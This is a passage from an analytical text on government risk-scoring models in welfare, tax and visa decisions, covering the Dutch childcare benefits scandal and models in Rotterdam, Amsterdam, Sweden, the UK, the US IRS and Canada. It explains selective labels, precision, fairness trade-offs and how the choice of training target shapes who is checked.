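The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated every way the office used nationality in childcare benefit. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the office had acted unlawfully in keeping the second nationalities of Dutch claimants, using nationality as an indicator in the model, and using it to search for organised fraud. It also found the last two uses discriminatory. By law, a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model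 had an indicator only for nationality. In 2017 the tax administration had told the authority that it did not use nationality to choose claims for extra checks, a statement the head of Toeslagen withdrew in 2019. Nextens reported that the authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

### Group investigations by the fraud teams

Parents could also come under suspicion without any score. From 2013 a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators), with members from several parts of the tax administration, looked for people who organised fraud. Its investigations usually began with a suspicion about one childcare agency, and the benefits office could then examine every parent who used that agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman condemned the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one of these investigations.

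Officials chose the groups themselves, sometimes by nationality. In July 2013 the office ordered a monthly count of claimants by nationality to spot sudden increases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, after which the office investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants. An official found these claimants with a database search, not a model.

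The group investigations were not completely separate from the model, although the ministry told parliament in December 2021 that they were. Four months later it corrected this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), which reported that the team screening fraud tips had added risk scores to its assessments. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) gives the results of a subsequent investigation by the accountancy firm PwC. Scores helped to start three group investigations, for which PwC could not establish the number of people affected, and played a part in three others, which covered 171 people. These findings count against the claim that the model drove the group investigations, though PwC also found that the office had shared scores internally on request without keeping a record.

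### The all-or-nothing reading

Once a claim reached an official, however it got there, the office applied the law strictly, an approach the Dutch called "all or nothing". If a document was missing, or the parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid, the official could treat the entire claim as unjustified, stop the benefit and reclaim what the office had already paid.

Yara and Pieter are invented parents who each have childcare costs of €10,000 a year. Yara has a very low income and gets 96% back, and Pieter has a high income and gets 33.3%. Each underpays their contribution to the nursery by €50. A proportional rule would still pay each parent their own percentage, but of the €9,950 the nursery received.

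| | Yara | Pieter |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit paid in advance | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Repayment under a proportional rule | €48 | €17 |
| Repayment under all or nothing | €9,600 | €3,330 |

The strict reading multiplies Yara's debt by 200. It also demands the most from the poorest families, because the state had paid most of their childcare costs. Real debts could cover several years. In a summary of the case, the University of Antwerp puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000.

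Sometimes officials did not follow even a strict reading of the statute. If a parent did not answer a request for documents, the law required the office to send a reminder with a new deadline, and the office could stop the benefit only after that deadline had passed. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* counts 10,181 childcare claims that officials stopped after the model selected them. In 6,699 of them, the official had asked for documents but never sent a reminder.

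### The label of intent or gross negligence

A parent who could not repay at once could get a standard payment plan or ask for a personal one, which took account of what she could afford. The office refused a personal plan if it judged that the debt arose from intent or gross negligence. Applying this standard properly means looking at what the parent did and knew. To get through thousands of requests, officials used a shortcut. According to Amnesty, they classified the debt as intent or gross negligence by default when it exceeded €3,000.

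Yara's €9,600 debt would put her over that threshold, so a missing €50 could count as evidence of bad faith. She could then lose the chance of an affordable repayment plan, and the tax administration might seize money or refuse to join a voluntary debt settlement. The ministry has acknowledged that the label pushed some people below the subsistence level.

The label seems to have depended more on the size of the debt than on the parent's conduct. Officials applied it after 12% of the childcare selections but only 1% of the housing benefit selections, where sums were much smaller. The office itself offers the threshold as a possible explanation. This shortcut was closer to Robodebt than the risk model was, because a threshold that somebody chose replaced a judgment the office was supposed to make about each person.

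### The courts until October 2019

Parents who lost their objection and their first court case could make a final appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State. The office argued that the general act on income-related benefits required it to reclaim the full amount and left no room to consider proportionality. The Division accepted this argument in a series of cases. Lower courts then had little reason to rule otherwise, and officials could tell parents that they had no choice under the law.

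On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its position. It held that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and that the office had to weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. The wording of the act had not changed, so the strict reading was one interpretation of a written rule, and the office and the judges could have chosen a milder one earlier.

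In Australia, the tribunal found the flaw in Robodebt early, but the department ignored the finding. The Dutch courts approved the office's interpretation of the rule, so a parent could go through every stage of appeal and still lose. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare claims officials checked because of the model, only 1,559 objected and 200 went on to court.

### Random selection as a test

If the office had drawn the same number of claims at random instead of building the model, officials would still have applied the all-or-nothing reading, and some parents with a €50 shortfall would still have received demands for thousands of euros. The most direct evidence for this comes from the office's other selection methods at the time. One of them, "high benefit, high risk", was a single written criterion that selected claims above a certain yearly amount.

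Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 selected by the high-benefit criterion. Officials treated the two groups similarly. They asked for documents in 448 of the model's files and 499 of the others, and made phone calls in 96 and 77 respectively. Excluding a subgroup made up entirely of recognised victims of the scandal, 146 of 500 people from the model's files were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 from the others.

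The match is less informative than it looks because the researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of claims that officials had stopped, cut sharply, cut slightly, left alone and raised. The sample therefore cannot show which method led to more stopped claims. Of the 100 people in the model's group whose benefit officials had raised, 32 were also recognised victims, and their trouble must have come mainly from some other decision. A person could therefore be a victim and have been selected with the model without that selection having caused the harm. The office also carried out the study itself, with two outside professors checking the design, and did not examine whether any decision had been correct.

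People the model selected fared worse in one respect. Officials could mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later claim or change to manual checking. They did this in 233 of the files the model selected and 186 of the others. Among people whose benefit they had stopped, they marked 91 of 100 in the model's files and 51 of 100 in the others.

Random selection would have changed who faced the harsh rule. About 4,000 of the roughly 20,000 people selected for childcare checks were not Dutch nationals. A random draw from all recipients would have included about 800. It would also have replaced many single parents on €15,000 a year with couples on much higher incomes, who had received less benefit and could more easily repay it. The harsh rule would still have done harm, but probably less, because the model selected the people whom the rule hurt most.

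If the office had kept the model and dropped the all-or-nothing reading, Yara would have owed €48. She might still have waited months for her money. Some of the 30% of people whose benefit stayed the same after a childcare check did. Foreign nationals would still have faced more checks because of their nationality, which the data protection authority found discriminatory regardless of what happened afterwards.

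### Blaming the algorithm or blaming the law

Amnesty makes the best-known case against the algorithm, arguing that the nationality indicator amounted to racial profiling, that the model reinforced existing inequalities, and that neither officials nor parents could find out why it had flagged a claim. The parliamentary inquiry that reported in February 2024 agreed on much of this. It found that the office had not corrected the model for bias, had spread unlawfully processed scores, and had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. It concluded that the model led to unequal treatment and stigma.

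These findings are well supported, but they concern the selection. Amnesty calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Government records show that 561 of the 600 sampled files from the childcare model contain an official's report on the case. This contradicts the University of Antwerp's summary, which says that the office stopped benefits on the model's prediction without any official assessing the case. A specialist could read the model's scorecards, which the data protection authority obtained and which list each indicator with its points. The model was a "black box", as Amnesty describes it, only to officials and parents, because the office did not show them the scorecards.

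The opposing view blames the legislature, the courts and the ministers. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, argues that weak control by parliament and judges helps explain how the scandal arose and why it lasted so long. The parliamentary committee of 2020, which called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, described a fraud policy that left almost no room for individual circumstances. It also reported that the office had to recover enough money to pay for its own anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to prefer large demands. Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble.

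Bouwmeester also points to Norway, where officials misapplied European rules on benefits for people who travelled abroad. Their errors led to at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful fraud convictions, which shows that officials can do this kind of damage without a learned model.

The victim counts support the second view as an explanation of the scandal's scale. By January 2024 the government had recognised as victims 4,451 of the people selected with the childcare model since 2014. Bouwmeester cites an estimate of 26,000 parents wrongly labelled as fraudsters, and the Antwerp summary puts the number who had to repay everything at 35,000. These totals count different things, but by either one, most victims were not selected with the model, and some of the 4,451 would have become victims without it. The model is, however, partly to blame for the unequal treatment of foreign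 nationals and poor parents, as are the officials who chose its indicators and those who searched for claimants by nationality.

### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that sum or more. Amnesty reports that complex procedures and changing political demands slowed the work, and that some parents would have to wait years.

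The payments compensate parents for harsh or biased treatment by the office, including treatment that followed selection with the model. Being selected does not by itself qualify a parent for payment. Amnesty asked the government to compensate parents for the discrimination in the selection itself. At the end of 2024, four and a half years after the data protection authority's report, the government had still not decided whether to do so.

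## Risk scores in welfare and tax: policy set by the training data

The Dutch childcare model was one of several that welfare and tax offices have used to decide whom to check. With these models, who gets checked depends largely on the past cases an agency collects and the outcome it chooses to predict.

### Learning from people someone chose to check

An office that wants to find errors would like to know P(error | features), the probability that a person with certain features has an error in their claim. Its records supply only P(error | features, checked), the probability among people with those features whom officials actually checked. The two are equal if, among people with the same features, officials were no more likely to check someone who had an error. Random checks meet this condition, but checks that follow a tip or an official's hunch usually do not. Bayes' rule gives the size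 of the gap:

P(error | features, checked) = P(error | features) × P(checked | error, features) / P(checked | features)

Suppose a town has 10,000 freelancers and 10,000 employees on benefits, and 2% of each group, or 200 people, have an error. Acting on tips, the office checks 200 freelancers and finds 60 errors. It checks 200 employees at random and finds 4. The office has checked 30% of the freelancers with errors but only 2% of freelancers overall, a ratio of 15, so a 2% error rate appears in the records as 30%. A model fitted to these 400 files will score every freelancer 15 times as high as an employee, including the thousands of freelancers nobody had a tip about.

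More data of the same kind will not fix this problem of selective labels. If the office now checks only people with high scores, it will collect many more files on freelancers and almost none on employees, and it will never learn from its records that employees make just as many mistakes. Models that sort visa applications can create the same feedback loop. Caf breaks the loop with yearly random checks, although most of them find nothing.

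### Precision and the people checked for nothing

Precision is the share of flagged people who really have an error. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants, or 2,000 people, have errors. A model flags 5,000 people and inspectors find 800 errors among them, a precision of 16%. That is eight times as many as the 100 or so they would have found in 5,000 random checks. But the inspectors also checked 4,200 people who had no errors and missed 1,200 errors among the people the model did not flag.

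Supporters can fairly argue that the model spares many people an unnecessary check, since finding 800 errors by random checks would take 40,000 checks, 39,200 of them on people with correct claims. Critics can fairly object that 84% of the people the model flags have correct claims. Overall accuracy doesn't help decide between these views, because the model classifies 94.6% of claimants correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

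Whether 4,200 wasted checks are acceptable depends on what a check involves. The number hardly matters if a clerk compares a claim with a payroll record and the claimant never notices, but it matters a lot if the office visits people's homes or withholds their money. It also matters whether the 4,200 are a cross-section of claimants or mostly people of one kind, which the precision figure doesn't show.

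### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them all with a learned model, built with the consultancy Accenture, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model. The city had given them the code and the model file, and had accidentally included the training data in another document.

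The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each of Rotterdam's 500 trees applied up to nine tests to a person's file, and each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' mistakes. The files held 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The training target was a "yes fraud" label, which officials also gave to people who had broken a rule by mistake.

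Rotterdam's training files came from random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, such as checks on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the files had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable, and being young raised a person's score. Lighthouse did not know which files came from the random checks, so it could not measure how much of the age effect was due to selection. Still, 52 files are very little evidence for a criterion that the city applied to every young person on welfare.

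The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, then of every 100 people the model selected for investigation, about 32 would be found in breach and 68 would not. That gain is small for a system with 315 variables, though the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell was somewhat too harsh in calling the model "essentially random guessing".

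To isolate the effect of one characteristic, Lighthouse made two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone in one copy had poor Dutch and everyone in the other had good Dutch. The model flagged people in the first copy 2.2 times as often. In the same test for gender, it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When Lighthouse changed several characteristics at once, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

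These tests show that the model scored people differently because of the characteristics, but not that its scores were wrong, since Lighthouse had no record of who had broken a rule. Even so, someone would have had to propose and defend a written rule with the same effect on migrant mothers.

The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the model's variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The model's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. According to the WIRED story, republished by the Pulitzer Center, the suspension followed criticism from outside auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged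 them.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. In 2019 it began work on Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who first screens welfare applications and sends doubtful ones to investigators. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which first appeared in MIT Technology Review, describes years of outside advice and bias testing. The designers used only 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score.

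The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of those files were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had sent only about 7% of people to investigators. The label was an official's opinion, and the city admitted that staff had interpreted it subjectively.

Amsterdam then had to decide what a fair model would be. The first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why this was difficult.

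| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The rows disagree because the groups had different recorded rates of applications that needed investigating, about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Call this rate p. Let s be the share of those applications that the model flags, and v its precision. The share of blameless people it wrongly flags is then:

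p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

If p differs between two groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same v, s and rate of wrongly flagged blameless people in both. Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and p itself may reflect how officials treated each group in the past. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm.

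The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged files without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

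The data scientists responded by reweighting the training files, making some count for more than others when fitting the model. Suppose there are 100 files from Western nationals, of which 40 are labelled as needing investigation, and 100 from non-Western nationals, of which 60 are. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 files and each of the other 60 Western files as 0.83, the Western group is split evenly between the two labels. Swapping the weights does the same for the non-Western group, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

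On the test data, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened one the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants. In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse, or April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and about the same proportion of its referrals were well-founded.

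Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which is easy to do when over half the training files carry the label. It found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The weights corrected a pattern in old files that may not have held for the people who applied in the summer of 2023. With 1,600 applications, chance may also have contributed.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager had wanted another year of testing. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the model since March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers, although it had measured their bias and not corrected it. A city spokesperson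 said the city's own policy favoured trust, but that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

### Sweden's benefit for parents of sick children

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a learned model to select claims for investigation in its temporary parental allowance program, which pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The agency refused to disclose the model's code or variables, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data from an official supervisory body's 2018 study of the model. The data covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

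The random group made it possible to compare the model's choices with how often each group actually made mistakes, which nobody could do in Rotterdam. The model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although women in the random group made no more mistakes. An older randomised experiment on the same benefit, *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), found that excess use made up 28% of men's use and 19% of women's. The model also selected people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish one, and people without a degree 3.3 times as often as graduates.

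As in Amsterdam, the measures conflict for some groups. When the model selected someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it selected someone with a Swedish background. This counts in the model's favour if selection only has to be efficient. That argument doesn't apply to women, because the model selected them more often than men and was right slightly less often when it did.

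The agency's own fairness test had two steps. The first compared each group's share of the model's selections with its share of the random sample, and a group failed only if its share had doubled or halved, or had moved by more than 30 percentage points. In the second, the agency examined the model's precision, but only for groups that had failed the first. When Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through both steps, only education failed the first and nothing failed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged. Lighthouse calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed the first step.

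The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's analysis. It replied that being selected is not a disadvantage because an investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. It did not explain why it had an equal-treatment test if being selected was not a disadvantage.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. It closed the case in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because the welfare agency had stopped using it that summer. The agency explained in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law, and that it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. An employer's record of which days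 a parent missed work bears directly on what the parent is owed. If it covers the right days, as Robodebt's annual totals did not, it is a better reason to question a claim than the parent's resemblance to people who made mistakes before.

### Universal Credit in the UK

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. After online applications opened, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model to score requests for advances. An employee reviews the riskiest requests and decides whether to pay.

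*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the first published figures on the model's results. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. The DWP estimates that fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but it credits other controls with most of the fall. It did not answer when asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

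The second range is wide partly because of selective labels. The DWP has no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it has no direct measure of the fraud that its controls miss, according to a summary of its letter to MPs by Beyond the Vote (2026). The department told parliament in 2025 that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*.

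In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment. The model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but staff rejected the two groups' referrals at the same rate. This is limited evidence of fairness, because staff knew that the model had marked the requests as risky. The model was also more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, and staff rejected a smaller share of their referrals, which suggests that it overrated their risk. The DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. The department also lacks data on race and several other characteristics, and Amnesty International told MPs that this may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination". The DWP responded that "real people always make the final call".

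The DWP has been extending the method. A senior official told MPs that it was working on models for undeclared partners, self-employment and capital, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and with what results for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a model that picks claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions.

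The two statements are compatible only if the first is read narrowly. A Targeted Case Review checks whether someone receives the right amount of Universal Credit, and it can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. A claimant who has to produce documents may not notice much difference between a review and an investigation. If the new model, like Caf's, is fitted only to overpayments, it will tend to miss people whom the DWP owes money.

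### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

The clearest evidence about training targets comes from tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

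Most of the gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers that is largest for those with children. The IRS was much more likely to audit Black claimants than other claimants. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often, but this explained only a small part of the gap.

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues fitted their own models to the results of random audits that the IRS carries out for research. These data are largely free of selective labels. They varied what the models predicted and compared which taxpayers each version would have selected for audit. Some models predicted whether a return contained more than a trivial underpayment. Choosing audits this way keeps down the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without a correction, and the IRS had treated a low rate as a sign of good selection. Other models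 predicted how many dollars the taxpayer had underpaid.

Two models trained on the same tax returns can rank them differently if one predicts whether a taxpayer underpaid and the other predicts by how much. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of a $1,000 underpayment, perhaps because the parent claimed a child who did not live with them for enough of the year. Another has a 20% chance of a $12,000 underpayment from unreported business income. A model that predicts any underpayment ranks the first return higher, 80% to 20%. A model that predicts dollars ranks the second higher, because its expected underpayment is $2,400, compared with $800 for the first.

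In the simulations, models designed to find the most unpaid tax did not select Black claimants for audit at higher rates, but models designed to keep the no-change rate low (the share of audits that find no change in tax owed) did. Black claimants were also selected at higher rates when the models looked only for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, and when the number of complicated returns that the IRS could audit was limited. Large underpayments among people claiming the credit often involve business income, which is harder to check by post and which fewer Black claimants report.

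The simulations show that the IRS's priorities were enough to cause a gap of the kind found in the audits, even if nobody at the agency looked at race. They do not reproduce the IRS's own selection program, which combined rules and scores and remains largely secret. The IRS had a reason for its priorities, since auditing a business return takes more staff time than sending a letter asking where a child lives.

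In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September he announced that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and would test changes to how it selected these returns.

### Choosing a target as making policy

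The IRS's measure of audit performance led it, in effect, to prefer small, likely errors by low-income parents to large, less certain ones by business owners. Congress did not enact that preference as a rule. If someone had proposed it, lawmakers could have argued about fairness, revenue and the cost of audits. Rotterdam made a similar choice when it labeled honest mistakes as fraud, as did Amsterdam when it copied its caseworkers' judgment, and these choices had large effects on who was investigated.

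Tax and welfare offices have a reasonable answer to this criticism. Legislatures have rarely specified whom to audit, and before these models officials relied on tips, hunches and unpublished lists of priorities. So a learned selection model mostly replaces officials' discretion, and seldom a written rule. It can also make the consequences of a choice easier to see. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model, and Elzayn and colleagues could test several audit policies on the same returns, which is impossible with hunches. Better measurement does not answer critics who object to predicting people's behaviour at all.

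Agencies often also argue that publishing how they select people would help fraudsters. This is a fair reason to keep some of a model's weights secret, but not its target or the results of random checks. For example, knowing that the Swedish model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men would not have helped a parent avoid detection.

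## Immigration: models trained on officials' past decisions

A visa officer has to predict what an applicant will do, whereas a welfare inspector can usually find out whether a claim was wrong. In Canada, an applicant gets a visitor visa only if they satisfy an officer that they will leave by the end of their authorised stay. Officers consider the applicant's reasons to return home and to overstay. A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but needs the court's permission first, and an applicant who wins usually gets a fresh decision by another officer.

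Wide discretion also limits what a model can learn from. When there is no settled fact to predict, an agency can train the model on its officers' past decisions, which is the second of the textbook's three forms of automation.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) tested a learned model on online visitor visa applications from China in 2017. It began using the model for all such applications in April 2018, added India the same year, and extended the method to every application from outside Canada in January 2022.

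An officer normally decides whether an applicant is eligible and whether they are admissible. Eligibility covers the requirements for a visit, including that the applicant is expected to leave afterwards, and admissibility covers matters such as security, crime and health. The model deals only with eligibility.

Written rules from experienced officers apply first and send certain files straight to a person, for example when a criminal record appears or a child travelling alone needs a consent letter. Software then sorts the remaining files using criteria it found in about three years of past decisions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's summary of released government documents, describes software that tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to find which went with approval or refusal. The result is a decision tree,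 a series of either/or questions that puts each file into exactly one group.

*Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on internal IRCC documents, reports that a group needed a 99% approval rate to enter the first tier, and that the China model built its third tier around a 40% refusal rate. Suppose officers had approved 4,960 of 5,000 past applicants (99.2%) who had visited Canada in the previous ten years and had a steady job, but only 1,100 of 2,000 first-time travellers without a job, a refusal rate of 45%. The first group would go into the first tier and the second into the third. The China model had five learned rules for the first tier and 159 for the other two.

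For a first-tier file, the system approves eligibility, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers assess all second- and third-tier files themselves. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) interviewed officials about the early system. One said the department chose a model that people could read because an uninterpretable one had performed only slightly better. Nalbandian also writes that the training files were all approvals, but Tao and Meurrens Law describe both approvals and refusals. Their account is more plausible, because software cannot learn to separate two outcomes from files that contain only one.

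Most of IRCC's automation doesn't use rules learned from officials' past decisions. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, learned rules help to decide visitor visas, extensions of visits and applications by spouses and partners. Work permits and electronic travel authorisations rely on rules that officers wrote.

### The case for triage

China and India supplied about a third of visitor visa applications in 2012 and just over half in 2018, while the total kept rising. IRCC argues that automatic approval of the easy files gives officers more time for the hard ones. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports 87% faster eligibility assessments for simple files and puts the cost of all the department's work on advanced analytics at about C$15 million over five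 years. IRCC (2022) announced that the system had helped sort and process more than 1 million applications by January 2022.

The 87% time saving applies to only one step. If eligibility and admissibility each took an officer ten minutes, the total for a simple file would fall from 20 minutes to 11.3, or by about 44%. That is a large saving across hundreds of thousands of files, and applicants with straightforward cases get their visas sooner. But these figures are not evidence that officers now spend longer on difficult cases or decide them better.

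IRCC also tests the model's approvals by sending 10% of first-tier files to officers each day for a full assessment, without telling them that the model has approved those files. From the launch to February 2020, officers agreed with the model 99% of the time, according to Nalbandian. The test is a good check that the model still matches current practice, but agreement is high partly because the model approves only the kinds of file that officers had almost always approved before. The test also leaves out the other two tiers, where a strong applicant may be waiting because people with similar files did badly in the past.

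### Copying the law, its interpretation or officers' habits

An officer might refuse one applicant because he admits he plans to stay for good, another because the office treats low savings as a sign that someone will overstay, and a third because the officer distrusts people from the applicant's country. The first refusal follows the law, the second follows the office's interpretation of it, and the third follows a habit with no legal basis. All three go into the training data as "refused".

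There is some evidence of such habits at IRCC. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (Bellissimo, 2022), an immigration lawyer's brief to parliament, cites a 2021 report on focus groups with the department's staff. Employees described widespread internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30", and a manager who said Latin American applicants came only to collect social insurance. These remarks are a reason to check whether officers decided cases fairly before using their decisions as a model for later ones, though they do not prove unfairness.

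According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review every rule before use. Reviewers can reject a rule that mentions something improper, but they will find it harder to notice that the rules leave out a group. If officers' distrust had kept approvals for one nationality at 90%, the software would find no group of those applicants with a 99% approval rate and would write no first-tier rule for them. Every rule could look innocent while that nationality got none of the faster treatment. Reviewers would have to count who reaches the first tier to find the problem.

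Courts correct decisions one at a time, which changes little of the data a model learns from. In October 2024 the Federal Court set aside a refusal to a woman from Iran who wanted to study in Canada. The officer had reasoned that she was less likely to go home because her child would travel with her, although her husband was staying behind. The court repeated an earlier judge's point that this reasoning would in effect mean refusing everyone who travels with a family member. IRCC sorts study permits with officers' written rules, so no learned model was involved. But if officers have reasoned the same way about visitors, a model fitted to their decisions could count an accompanying child against the applicant. A successful court case would change only one label among many thousands.

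IRCC could instead train a model on whether visitors left on time, which is closer to the legal question. It tracks bad conduct by people it has admitted and considers this when deciding whether to change its current model. But it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have gone home, so the outcome data would cover only the people officials chose to admit, a problem known as selective labels.

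### Canada's directive and impact assessments

Canada has more formal controls on these systems than most countries had when Canada began using them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took full effect in April 2020, requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system's likely effect on people and determines the required safeguards. The directive also requires departments to notify applicants, and it applies to partly automated decisions even when an officer signs them.

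IRCC published its assessment of the visitor visa system in January 2022, almost four years after it first put the system into full use. It rated the system's impact as moderate, the second of four levels. IRCC reasoned that applicants were not especially vulnerable because a refusal mainly affects travel plans or attendance at events. Tao objects to this reasoning. Some people apply to see a dying parent, and others need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum.

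The independent review was also limited. The National Research Council examined the method in 2018 and called it excellent, but Nalbandian points out that the council is itself a government body. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that this review does not cover everything the later directive requires.

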